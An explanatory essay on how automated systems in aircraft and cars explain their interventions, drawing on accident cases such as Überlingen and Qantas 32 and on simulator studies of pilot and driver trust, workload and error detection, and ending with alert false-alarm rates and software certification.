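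On 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian Tupolev flying over southern Germany to descend. Seconds later, the plane's collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb, but they kept descending. A DHL cargo Boeing was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The two planes collided over Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

An alert that gave a reason, such as "Climb: other aircraft descending", might have helped the Russian crew, because it would have shown them that the controller's instruction was dangerous. But they were already choosing between two urgent orders, and German investigators found that the rules on which to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, which settles the question before the flight, when there is time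 to explain the rule.

The wording of an order matters too. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to make pilots reduce their rate of climb or descent, but some increased it instead. A 2008 revision replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Neither phrase gives a reason, but the new one specifies what to do.

Orders from ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, are harder to explain fully. Engineers assign penalties to a collision, an unnecessary alert and a change of order. A computer then works backwards through a model of how encounters may develop and calculates the expected penalty for each possible order in each situation. This total adds the immediate penalty to the probability-weighted penalties of everything that could follow. The aircraft carries the resulting tables, and about once a second it looks up the order with the lowest expected penalty.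 An accurate explanation of a climb order might be that climbing had a slightly lower expected penalty than descending, which no pilot could use. Engineers and regulators can still use the tables by running millions of simulated encounters against them.

On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the advisory itself. This removes the delay, and the pilot monitors the maneuver instead of flying it.

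### The F-16's last second and a half

Auto-GCAS is for pilots who may be unable to respond. Hard turns can make a fighter pilot pass out by draining blood from the brain, and pilots can also lose track of which way is up. According to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

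Earlier systems gave warnings. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain that this was not enough because warnings were prone to false alarms, a disoriented pilot might misread them or pull the wrong way, and an unconscious pilot could not react. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out and his F-16 fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a wingman's radio calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Taiwan had not yet fitted Auto-GCAS to its F-16s, and lost one of them a month later.

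Auto-GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot in Arizona who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system had already begun the recovery when he came round and pulled up harder himself.

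Published counts of such saves differ. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) also reports 11 aircraft but quotes an official who counted 15 people. These figures all come from the manufacturer or the Air Force, which both helped develop the system, but at least one save is hard to dispute because the pilot was unconscious.

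The designers of Auto-GCAS put avoiding harm to the pilot or aircraft first, not impeding the mission second, and preventing collisions last. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. If it interrupted low-level attacks, they would soon stop using it and lose its protection when they needed it.

Engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable, to find out what they would consider an interruption. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier projects had measured the margin as height above the ground, but this one used time, and a single equation approximated the pilots' limit. Lyons and his co-authors call the gap between that limit and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget". Koltai, Ho and colleagues report that it was 1.5 seconds in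 *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*.

The engineers set the system to act only after a competent, conscious pilot would already have pulled up. This unusual design avoids the need for an explanation, because any pilot able to object at that point would not want to.

### Why pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots' trust depended most on the absence of false alarms. It also depended on having seen the system work in tests, on a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training, and on a cue that let them anticipate the manoeuvre. The cue is a pair of chevrons, or arrowheads, that move in from the sides of the head-up display and meet in the middle when the pull-up begins.

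Koltai and her co-authors asked the pilots how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale. Most chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Eleven of the pilots also drew how their trust had changed. Most trusted the system less than its abilities justified at first, and moved closer to the right level with experience, though they stayed slightly sceptical.

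The pilots disagreed about the chevrons. Some wanted them because they let a pilot pull up before the system did. Others feared that pilots would use them to judge how low they could fly. Pilots who tested the aircraft during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, and those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Three of the 15 said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one admitted being more comfortable flying low.

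A display that accurately shows where the machine will step in also shows pilots how much risk they can take before it does. This argument against transparency does not arise in the airliner cases. If pilots fly lower as a result, they depend more on a system that its designers expected to prevent at most 98% of past accidents of this kind. A former Taiwanese F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system, Auto-GCAS, could not act if the mission computer supplying its data had failed.

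Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that the test pilots may have been too favourable because they had helped to develop the system. Interviews with ordinary F-16 pilots partly address that concern. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) found that these pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, partly because they had heard about the lives it had saved. Most had to rely on such reports, since only about 12% of 142 operational pilots in a separate survey had experienced an activation. Activations did not damage the system's reputation, and pilots tended to blame hardware for faults. Ho and colleagues also found that the anticipation cue might change how pilots flew in operations.

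### An aircraft that announces its own landing

Garmin Autoland takes over for much longer, choosing an airport, descending, landing and stopping on the runway. Because the passengers may never have flown a plane, voice messages and a simplified screen explain what the system is doing. NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport* reports that it also broadcasts its route and planned landing to controllers.

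Garmin Autoland first landed an aircraft in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when it brought down a Beechcraft King Air near Denver. Thurber (2025), in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, notes that the two pilots were the only people on board and neither was incapacitated. The aircraft had suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system activated automatically. After some confusion, they decided to leave it engaged and monitor it because flying conditions were difficult, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*.

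Autoland's automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", which the operator later denied (Particle News, *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*). The software had inferred incapacity from the circumstances but announced it as a fact. A call such as "no pilot response, automatic landing in progress" would have been safer because it reports only what the system could detect. The mistake did no harm, since controllers needed to keep other aircraft away in either case.

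The announcements were useful even to the conscious pilots. They gave continuous information about where the aircraft was going, so the pilots could judge for several minutes whether to let it carry on. However, the pilots could only leave the system in charge or take over completely.

### When a short cue is enough

Pilots can manage with a word or a symbol when training has taught them what to do. An F-16 pilot who feels the pull-up has nothing to decide, and an airline pilot who hears "Climb" has one action to perform. Both interventions soon end and leave the pilot with a flyable aircraft. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) recommends combining transparency with training in varied scenarios. Judging by the Überlingen collision, those scenarios should include a conflict between the machine and another source of authority, since a crew that has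 only practised obeying TCAS may hesitate when a controller disagrees.

Qantas 72 shows that leaving a short intervention unexplained can be unsafe. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, but the faulty data began two minutes earlier and continued afterwards. The crew needed information for as long as the fault could cause another dive. Designers should therefore consider how long the danger lasts, as well as how long the system moves the controls.

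When an intervention continues or repeats, pilots need to see what the system is doing, which sensor reading it is acting on and how to stop it. The Lufthansa crew had to hold the stick back to counter the system until engineers helped them find the cause. A second activation soon after the first is a sign that something is wrong with either the aircraft's situation or the data. A system could respond by returning control to the pilots, as the redesigned MCAS does after one activation, or by displaying the reading for the crew to check.

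These cases involve different aircraft and differently trained pilots, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a cue. Koltai and her co-authors proposed a better controlled test using the F-16's chevrons. Some pilots would fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without, to see whether the display changed how low they flew.

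## What experiments show about explaining to pilots and drivers

In a simulator, experimenters can put many people through the same event and change only the information the machine gives them. Crash investigators can often work out what the crew saw, but they cannot rerun the flight with a better display.

Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things and call all of them benefits of transparency. Four outcomes need to be kept apart:

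- trust, or how willing people are to rely on the system, usually measured with a questionnaire
- understanding, or whether people know what the system is doing and will do next
- workload, or how much mental effort the task takes
- performance when the system is wrong, such as rejecting bad advice or taking over in time

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. How well people perform when the system is wrong matters most for safety, because pilots and drivers supervise automation largely to catch its mistakes, but few experiments have measured this well.

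### Trust and warranted trust

Lyons and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of something one has little ability to monitor. They distinguish it from trustworthiness, which refers to the qualities that should earn trust, such as reliability. Trust is warranted when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on a system when they shouldn't, and too little leads them to ignore one that would help.

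Suppose a flight planner makes 20 recommendations, of which 18 are good. A pilot accepts 15 of the good ones and one of the bad ones when the planner gives no reasons, but accepts all 20 when it does. The second bad recommendation could do more harm than the three extra good ones do good. Yet a questionnaire would probably show higher trust, and a count of accepted recommendations would make the explanations look successful. An experiment that used only good recommendations could not detect this problem.

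F-16 test pilots trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because of its record. A well-worded explanation can raise trust without such a record, so an experimenter who finds that trust has risen still has to show that the increase was justified.

### A model with three levels

Much of this research uses a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014, called situation-awareness-based agent transparency. It builds on Endsley's theory that people perceive the elements of a situation, work out what they mean and predict what will happen next. The model sorts the information a machine can give into three levels:

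1. What is the system doing or trying to do?
2. Why is it doing that?
3. What should I expect to happen next?

These are three of Wiener's four cockpit questions; the missing one is "How did I get here?" A display that covers all three levels is not necessarily the best. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues point out in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

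The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, which Joseph Mercado and colleagues published in 2016. Participants planned missions for several uncrewed vehicles using a software agent that offered a preferred plan and an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because it did not fit outside information such as the commander's intent. As the agent gave more levels of information, participants chose better plans and trusted it more, and neither their workload nor response time increased.

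This is stronger evidence than a rise in trust alone, because participants had to reject the agent's first choice when it was wrong. But Skraaning and colleagues were not persuaded when they reviewed tests of the model in 2020. They noted that the trust result held only in specific blocks of the data, and that Mercado's team had reported nothing on situation awareness. Other experiments found small improvements in situation awareness or none. Effects on workload were mostly weak, although one experiment found large effects on some aspects of workload. Task performance only sometimes improved as the model predicted.

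Skraaning and his co-authors also found that designers had put similar information at different levels in different displays, and sometimes within the same display. Experiments on "level 2" from different laboratories may therefore not be comparable. They wanted more experiments to include a baseline condition.

The levels can be hard to tell apart even in ordinary speech. For *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected explanations from 35 experienced drivers and driving instructors about 2,050 events on the roads of Brisbane. Three trained annotators independently marked a sample for perception, comprehension and prediction. One found a prediction in 72% of the explanations, another in 60% and the third in 13%. The team concluded that the third had interpreted prediction differently, although all three had used the same guidelines. A designer told to provide "level 3 information"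 could have the same difficulty deciding what counts as a prediction.

Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2022 review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Across 17 controlled experiments in safety-critical fields, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had built the information into the main display. These findings make it reasonable to expect transparency to help, but "performance" in such a review can include routine work in which the system is right.

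### Choosing an airport in an emergency

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends an airport, runway and route when an aircraft has to divert. In a simulator study of the planner, many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and winds. Those who chose a long runway over a safer option tended to crash. The researchers suspected that these pilots would have chosen differently if they had known the risk.

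*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) compared ways of presenting possible diversions to pilots. Twelve airline pilots worked through six emergencies on slides, with no time limit, and ranked the diversions. Every version showed the weather, the runway details and a map. One version added the probability of landing successfully at the first attempt. Another added both that probability and the reasons behind it, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

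Pilots trusted the planner more when it gave reasons than when it gave no assessment. All 12 preferred the version with reasons, and their workload did not change significantly. Their safety ratings for each diversion also moved closer to the planner's.

The experiment was more revealing in emergencies where the pilots had information that the planner lacked. In one, a passenger needed medical help, but the planner had no information about passengers and so could not recommend the best airport. The researchers compared each pilot's ranking with the planner's and with a ranking pooled from all the pilots. In the table, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

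| Comparison | No assessment | Probability only | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, when it had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With the planner, when it lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| With the pooled ranking, when the planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When the planner lacked a relevant fact, its reasons seem to have moved pilots towards its ranking and away from their colleagues' pooled ranking. Ho and colleagues suggested that the reasons may have been too convincing and caused over-trust. However, none of these changes was statistically significant, and the pooled ranking was not an independent expert answer. The pilots may also have disagreed about how much a hospital near the airport should count. Ho and colleagues concluded that sharing an automated system's logic helps operators trust it appropriately,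 but this part of their data gives that conclusion little support.

Sadler and colleagues made the task more realistic. Twelve airline pilots, acting as ground staff under time pressure, used a newer version of the planner to divert six aircraft at a time. Each pilot made 36 diversions. The researchers used the same three kinds of explanation and recorded whether pilots checked the planner's sources and looked at other airports.

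Trust ratings rose again and were highest for the version that gave reasons. Pilots checked the airport weather reports or approach charts for 62% to 65% of the aircraft when the planner gave no assessment, and for 28% to 44% when it gave a probability, with or without reasons. When the recommended diversion was low-risk, an assessment made them look at alternatives about half as often. When it was high-risk, they looked at alternatives about three-quarters of the time in all versions. They seemed to believe the planner's risk estimate, but not that it had found the best airport.

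Pilots who saw only the probability checked about as often as those who also saw the written reasons. The abstract says that pilots agreed with the recommendations more often as transparency increased, but the effect was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Agreement was already high, between 73% and 95%.

Every recommendation in this experiment was the best available by the planner's own calculation, so checking less was an efficient use of limited time. If the planner had been wrong, checking less would have made the mistake harder to catch. Sadler and colleagues present less checking and higher trust as evidence that transparency helps people rely on automation, but their experiment could not distinguish sensible reliance from complacency.

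### When pilots have other things to do

Participants in the planner experiments mainly evaluated recommendations, and explanations may work differently for someone who is also flying. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave 24 US Army aviators several computer tasks to do at once, imitating the demands of a cockpit. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the work. In some sessions, a display showed what the automation was doing and why. The researchers also varied whether aviators chose to hand over a task or the software took it over automatically.

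The explanatory display increased workload and made aviators less efficient at multitasking and monitoring. They also understood and predicted the situation better without it. Their trust did not change significantly. Being able to choose when to hand over a task had a larger effect on understanding than the display did, and also raised trust. The best combination was a display without explanations and a voluntary handover, and the worst was an explanatory display and a forced handover.

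Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasons by default in demanding Army flying and showing them selectively or on request. One laboratory task isn't enough to justify that recommendation, since another display might have been easier to read. But the recommendation is consistent with what the National Academies expected of busy operators and with a 2009 experiment in a nuclear control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. According to Skraaning and colleagues, making the automation highly visible in that experiment overloaded operators and distracted them from their core tasks.

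These results don't necessarily contradict Mercado's. His participants had to judge a plan, so reading about it was part of the job. The Army aviators, however, had to look away from one task to read about another. For pilots in their position, a good explanation may have to replace something already on the display.

### A display that interprets modes

In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021), the human-factors researcher Randall Mumaw proposed a similar replacement, an "interpreter display" that would translate the mode labels of the autopilot and autothrottle into the behaviour pilots should expect from the aircraft.

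On the Turkish Airlines flight that crashed near Amsterdam, a false altimeter reading led the automation to hold the engines at idle. A message telling the pilots that the engines would stay at idle would still have been true. A display of consequences can therefore be accurate even when a display of reasons would repeat the system's error.

Mumaw's paper proposes a design but doesn't report a trial with pilots. A fair trial would compare the interpreter with today's labels during a rare, misleading mode change, while the crew was busy. It would also need to measure what pilots stopped looking at when they read the interpreter. If designers added it beside the existing labels, pilots might understand the modes better but take longer to notice a falling airspeed.

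### "How" and "why" messages for drivers

Drivers have even less time to read, so several experiments have used speech. In the 2015 paper *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Jeamin Koo and colleagues studied 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some heard what the car was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. Asking drivers only which message they preferred would therefore not have identified the safest one.

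A likely explanation is that drivers can already feel a car braking, whereas the message "obstacle ahead" tells them where to look. The result is limited because the experiment tested how safely people drove with a car that gave advance notice of its actions, not whether they could recognise phantom braking.

### Catching what the car has missed

The opposite failure occurs when a car fails to detect a real hazard and so gives no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure in *From Awareness to Intent*. They tested whether drivers could catch silent failures when shown what the car had detected and where it planned to go.

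The researchers put 48 drivers in a moving simulator that projected graphics onto the view of the road. Twelve drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, 12 saw a green line along its planned path, 12 saw both and 12 saw neither. Each driver faced six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. In these events the hazard had no box around it, the green line ran through it, or both. The car never asked the driver to take over.

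Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their own situation awareness higher than drivers who saw no graphics. They also rated it higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path, perhaps because the combination was too cluttered. The planned path raised trust by about 16 points on a scale where the average rating was 46, and adding boxes to the path raised it by about 21.

That rise in trust should worry designers, because drivers gave these ratings straight after the car had been about to hit something. Some may have valued the display because it revealed the car's bad plan, which would be a sensible reason to trust the display. But Wang and colleagues were asking about trust in automated driving, and they count the increase as an advantage of showing the path. Revealing a bad plan does not by itself justify more trust in a car that has just come close to hitting a pedestrian.

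Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events analysed. The type of display had no statistically significant effect of its own on whether they succeeded or how early they acted. Lighting and visibility mattered much more. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night and about a second later when something initially hid the hazard.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the displays helped indirectly. In their statistical model, the displays raised awareness, and drivers with higher awareness were more likely to take over successfully. Boxes had the largest indirect effect and were the only display with a significant indirect effect on how early drivers acted.

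The link between awareness and success is the weak point, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had gone. Someone who had just avoided a pedestrian could easily remember being more alert than they were. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also recorded brain activity and found that a pattern associated with attention was stronger in drivers who reported higher awareness. This gives the ratings some independent support, but the model containing that result explained only about 5% of the variation in brain activity.

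The experiment could also have missed a real benefit, because with 12 drivers per display it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The paper is also inconsistent about awareness at night, which is lower in its tables but higher in its discussion.

The boxes might reduce the time that an attentive driver spends waiting for the car to react, but they are unlikely to help a driver who is looking at a phone. A driver can notice that a box is missing only after seeing the pedestrian who should be inside it. The missing box then indicates that the car has not detected the pedestrian and is unlikely to stop. The display cannot reveal a hazard that neither the driver nor the car has noticed.

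### What passengers make of explanations

Passengers mostly have no controls, so experiments on them usually measure how they feel. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, published in 2024, Daniel Omeiza and colleagues gave 39 people simulated rides in a self-driving car that sometimes misidentified what was around it, and compared specific explanations with more abstract ones. Specific explanations can make the car's mistakes easier to notice. If the car takes a cyclist for a pedestrian, for instance, "stopping for a pedestrian" is visibly wrong, but "stopping for a road user" is still true.

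Passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the car made few perception errors, but they became more anxious when the explanations revealed errors. The anxious passengers had learned something true about the car, so their lower trust was better warranted. In a car with a stop button, that lower trust might also lead them to press the button sooner. Vague messages did not reliably reassure passengers, since Omeiza and colleagues found that hiding errors in this way lowered feelings of safety.

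A car can also explain its actions incorrectly while driving correctly. Robert Kaufman and colleagues tested how such explanations affected 232 people in *What Did My Car Say?*, also from 2024. Incorrect explanations made people less comfortable relying on a simulated self-driving car and less confident in it. People also rated its driving as worse, although it drove identically with correct and incorrect explanations. The effect was greater when the error was more serious or the situation more dangerous.

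These people may have been reasonable. A wrong explanation is evidence that the car might soon make a driving mistake if the same software detects objects and produces the explanation, but it is much weaker evidence if a separate program writes the explanations. Passengers can't tell which kind of car they are in, and with learned systems even the engineers may not know whether a stated reason is the real one.

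A correct explanation can still be unwelcome. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 41 people rode as passengers in a virtual self-driving car while watching the road or using a phone. One version of the car announced every event immediately. The other announced events immediately, after 20 seconds or not at all, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance, so the car did not have to detect whether a passenger was busy.

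Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less disruptive, but trusted both versions equally. The researchers think delaying a message preserves useful information, and that a silent message is suitable when passengers can already see what is happening. These results support speaking less to people who have nothing to do, but they provide little evidence about drivers, because a message 20 seconds late would usually be useless to someone driving.

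### Detecting errors or raising confidence

The experiments on operators and drivers look less consistent when their outcomes are set side by side:

| Experiment | Trust | Understanding | Workload | Performance when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Higher | Not reported | No increase | Better choice of plans |
| Ho and colleagues | Higher | Not tested directly | No significant change | Possibly worse, but not significant |
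| Sadler and colleagues | Higher | Not tested directly | Not reported | Not tested |
| Vogl and colleagues | No significant change | Lower | Higher | Not a main outcome |
| Wang and colleagues | Higher with the planned path | Higher with boxes, by drivers' own ratings | Not reported | No significant direct effect |

Mercado's experiment is the clearest case of explanations helping people reject bad advice. The planner experiments mainly showed that explanations raised confidence and reduced checking. The boxes in Wang's simulator may have helped drivers detect errors, but the evidence depends on drivers' own ratings.

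In both Mercado's and Ho's experiments, people had information that the software lacked. Mercado's participants used it to overrule the software more successfully when they got more explanation, but Ho's pilots seem to have moved closer to the planner. Chance could account for this difference, since each of the 12 pilots saw only two emergencies with each version. The tasks also differed, because Mercado's had a correct answer and Ho's partly depended on how pilots weighed safety against medical care.

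The content of the explanation could matter as well. The planner's reasons covered the route, the approach and the runway, but not the fact that it had ignored the sick passenger. A pilot reading three sound reasons for choosing an airport could easily forget a fourth consideration missing from the list. A simple way to test this would be to add "passenger's condition not considered". Endsley's account of transparency already includes the information a system lacks, but experimenters have more often added reasons for a recommendation than reasons to doubt it.

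Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody's life is at risk and sessions last only hours. Pilots and drivers use real automation for years, and their trust in it changes as they gain experience. They may stop reading a display that seems helpful on the first day, or find a cluttered one easier to use with practice, so short experiments could overestimate or underestimate how useful a display is.

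Failures are also far too common in these tests to be realistic. Mercado's agent was wrong in three of eight missions. Wang's drivers practised one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive, so they had good reason to watch the car closely. Real failures can be as rare as the one that made Qantas flight 72 dive. People who have just seen several failures may check a display carefully but might ignore it after a year without any.

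Experimenters could get closer to real conditions by letting people use a reliable system for a long time and then introducing one unexpected failure. That would give only one useful observation per person, because a second failure would no longer be a surprise. If half of drivers caught the failure without an explanation and 80% caught it with one, an experiment would need nearly 40 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by a standard statistical calculation. Comparing four displays, as Wang and colleagues did, would take about 160 drivers.

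## What explanation costs in time, complexity and reliability

Even a display that helped every driver in a simulator would take time to read, draw some attention from the road and need engineers to keep it accurate. How serious these drawbacks are depends largely on whether the machine waits for a person before it acts.

### Seconds and metres

A car at 110 km/h travels about 76 metres during a spoken message of 2.5 seconds. This figure is illustrative, and a driver may start to react before the message ends.

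An attentive driver typically takes about 1.5 seconds to get a foot onto the brake when something unexpected happens. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds to cover slower drivers. The message can therefore last as long as the reaction it is meant to prompt. If a driver hears the whole message, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops about 189 metres from where the message began. If the driver had seen the obstacle at that point and reacted without waiting for a message, the car would have stopped in about 113 metres.

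The message does not increase the stopping distance if the car brakes first and plays it while braking. TCAS similarly gives its order immediately, without a reason.

Pilots often have more time than drivers, but they need more because they have to work out what is wrong. The Turkish Airlines crew near Amsterdam took nine seconds from the stall warning to full thrust. The Ethiopian crew probably moved the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first started. These times include diagnosis and discussion, so they can't be compared with a driver's braking time. A 2.5-second message that shortened the Ethiopian crew's diagnosis by ten seconds would have been well worth hearing. To help the crew near Amsterdam, a message would have had to come before the stall warning.

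### More than a hundred checklists

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney as Qantas flight 32, with 469 people aboard. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in the inner left engine burst. Fragments went through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires, according to the ATSB's final report.

The A380's alerting system, ECAM, displays faults and the procedures for handling them. It draws on 1,220 checklists and 250,000 sensor parameters, according to *Photos*, a page on the website of QF32's captain, Richard de Crespigny. He estimated in Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2012) that his crew received more than 120 checklists. He said they needed an hour to identify all the threats.

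ECAM already limits how much the crew must attend to at once. It has three levels of alert, puts the most important procedure first and interrupts a less important one if something worse comes up. It also divides a flight into 12 phases and suppresses messages that would distract the crew in a particular phase. The crew told controllers they would need about 30 minutes to work through the messages, but the initial procedures took about 50.

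The crew spent some of that time on fuel procedures they had already completed, which reappeared after another procedure reset the computer that manages fuel quantity. At one point the fuel page stayed on the screen for eight minutes while they tried to understand what it meant for a badly damaged system. They decided not to transfer any more fuel because they were unsure whether the system was intact.

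The crew also had to decide whether to trust ECAM. It showed a fault in the yellow hydraulic system, although the damage was on the side of the aircraft that housed the green one. The pilots opened the engine and hydraulic pages to check, discussed it for some time and concluded that ECAM was probably working.

Meanwhile, cabin crew who had seen the damaged wing tried to contact the captain and got no response. The pilots had time to acknowledge a message from Qantas about the faults but not to answer it. The second officer went into the cabin to look for damage, and a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the fuel leak in the tail camera's view on the entertainment system.

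Airbus told the ATSB that every ECAM message reflected a real condition of the aircraft and was therefore valid. De Crespigny, replying to a reader on his website, QF32 (2012), wrote that many of the checklists were correct but many were incorrect, partly because of failed sensors. Airbus and de Crespigny may have meant different things, since a message can accurately report a fuel imbalance while its procedure, written for an intact wing, would send more fuel into a leaking tank.

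Nobody aboard was hurt, but the crew had unusual advantages. There were five pilots in the cockpit, two of them there for a training check, and the aircraft stayed controllable and had plenty of fuel. The crew regularly reconsidered whether to continue with the checklists or land. They would have left most of the checklists unread if the wing had been on fire. De Crespigny told Flight Safety Australia that he would then have put the aircraft straight down on land or water.

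A single message such as "engine debris has cut wiring in the left wing" might have saved much of that hour. The aircraft had no sensor that could detect this, so ECAM displayed the resulting faults separately and the crew had to work out how they were connected. Removing messages would have given the crew less to read, but it would not have told them the cause.

### Why most alerts can be false

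Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong most of the times it sounds, because collisions are so uncommon.

Suppose a hazard arises once in 100,000 hours, the system detects 99% of hazards, and false alerts come once in 10,000 hours. In 100,000 hours there will be, on average, 0.99 true alerts and 10 false ones, so about 9% of alerts will be true.

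The table varies this illustrative case:

| Design | True alerts per 100,000 hours | False alerts per 100,000 hours | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Catches every hazard | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Warns earlier, with ten times as many false alerts | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Has a tenth as many false alerts | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| Needs two sensors to agree | 0.98 | 0.1 | 91% |

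Better detection makes almost no difference to the share, because the false alerts outnumber the hazards. Earlier warnings give people more time but can make the share much worse. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an early alert is more likely to be unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the danger passes without anyone acting. The last row assumes that the sensors miss hazards independently and that only 1% of false alerts come from a cause that affects both. Requiring both sensors to agree roughly doubles the missed hazards, from 1% to 2%.

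In the original case, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get a false alert about once in 12 years, too rarely to be much of a nuisance. But the pilot's first alert would probably be false. An airline that flies 350,000 hours a year would have about 35 false alerts and three or four true ones each year, and its pilots would hear about them from each other.

An alert that is correct 9% of the time may still be worth obeying. If responding always prevents the accident, it is worthwhile when the accident would do more than about ten times as much harm as an unnecessary response. A driver should glance at the road for such an alert, but braking hard in dense traffic is harder to justify.

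A reason such as "stopped car in your lane" gives the driver something to check, whereas "collision risk: high" only repeats the alert. Checking takes time, so such a reason suits an early alert better than a late one.

### When the message itself needs certifying

The equipment that produces an explanation can also fail. A system that tells pilots "nose-down trim: left vane high, right vane normal" needs readings from both vanes and a rule for how far and how long they must differ before the message appears. The message also needs a place on the display, a priority among the other alerts, and a list of flight phases in which to suppress it.

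Explanations quickly increase the amount of testing needed. For illustration, if a message can give five reasons, in 12 flight phases, with the sensor input either good, missing or wrong, there are 5 × 12 × 3 = 180 cases to test. This count excludes cases where several alerts appear together. The error that disabled Boeing's AOA DISAGREE alert was in this part of the system, the display software.

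Aircraft manufacturers generally develop software under DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept. It has five levels of rigour, and the level depends on how much harm the software could do by failing. Regulators use the same categories of harm to limit how often a system may fail:

| Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives developers must meet |
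|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

The objectives of DO-178C include tracing each requirement to the code and tests that cover it. At level A, developers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and independent reviewers must check more of the work. The failure probabilities apply to the whole system, and DO-178C does not assign one to the software. The software level determines how carefully people write and check the code.

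Engineers have to consider that an explanatory display may give a wrong explanation or none at all. A missing explanation usually leaves pilots no worse off than in an aircraft without the display, but a wrong one can lead them to do something dangerous. FAA guidance already makes this distinction for existing cockpit displays. It normally classes misleading pitch and bank on both pilots' main displays as catastrophic, but classes the loss of that information on both displays as major or hazardous if the standby instrument still works.

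A message that says why a system is pushing the nose down could need level A software if a crew that believed a wrong message might leave the nose down near the ground. A message telling passengers why the aircraft is turning might need only level D. Designers can reduce the development work by limiting what pilots are supposed to do in response to an explanation, but this also makes the explanation less useful.

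The FAA's 2024 system safety rule may make optional displays cheaper because it no longer requires proof that equipment functions properly when installed if safe operation does not depend on that equipment. A manufacturer could try to argue that explanations qualify, but it would still have to show that a faulty explanation could not endanger the aircraft.

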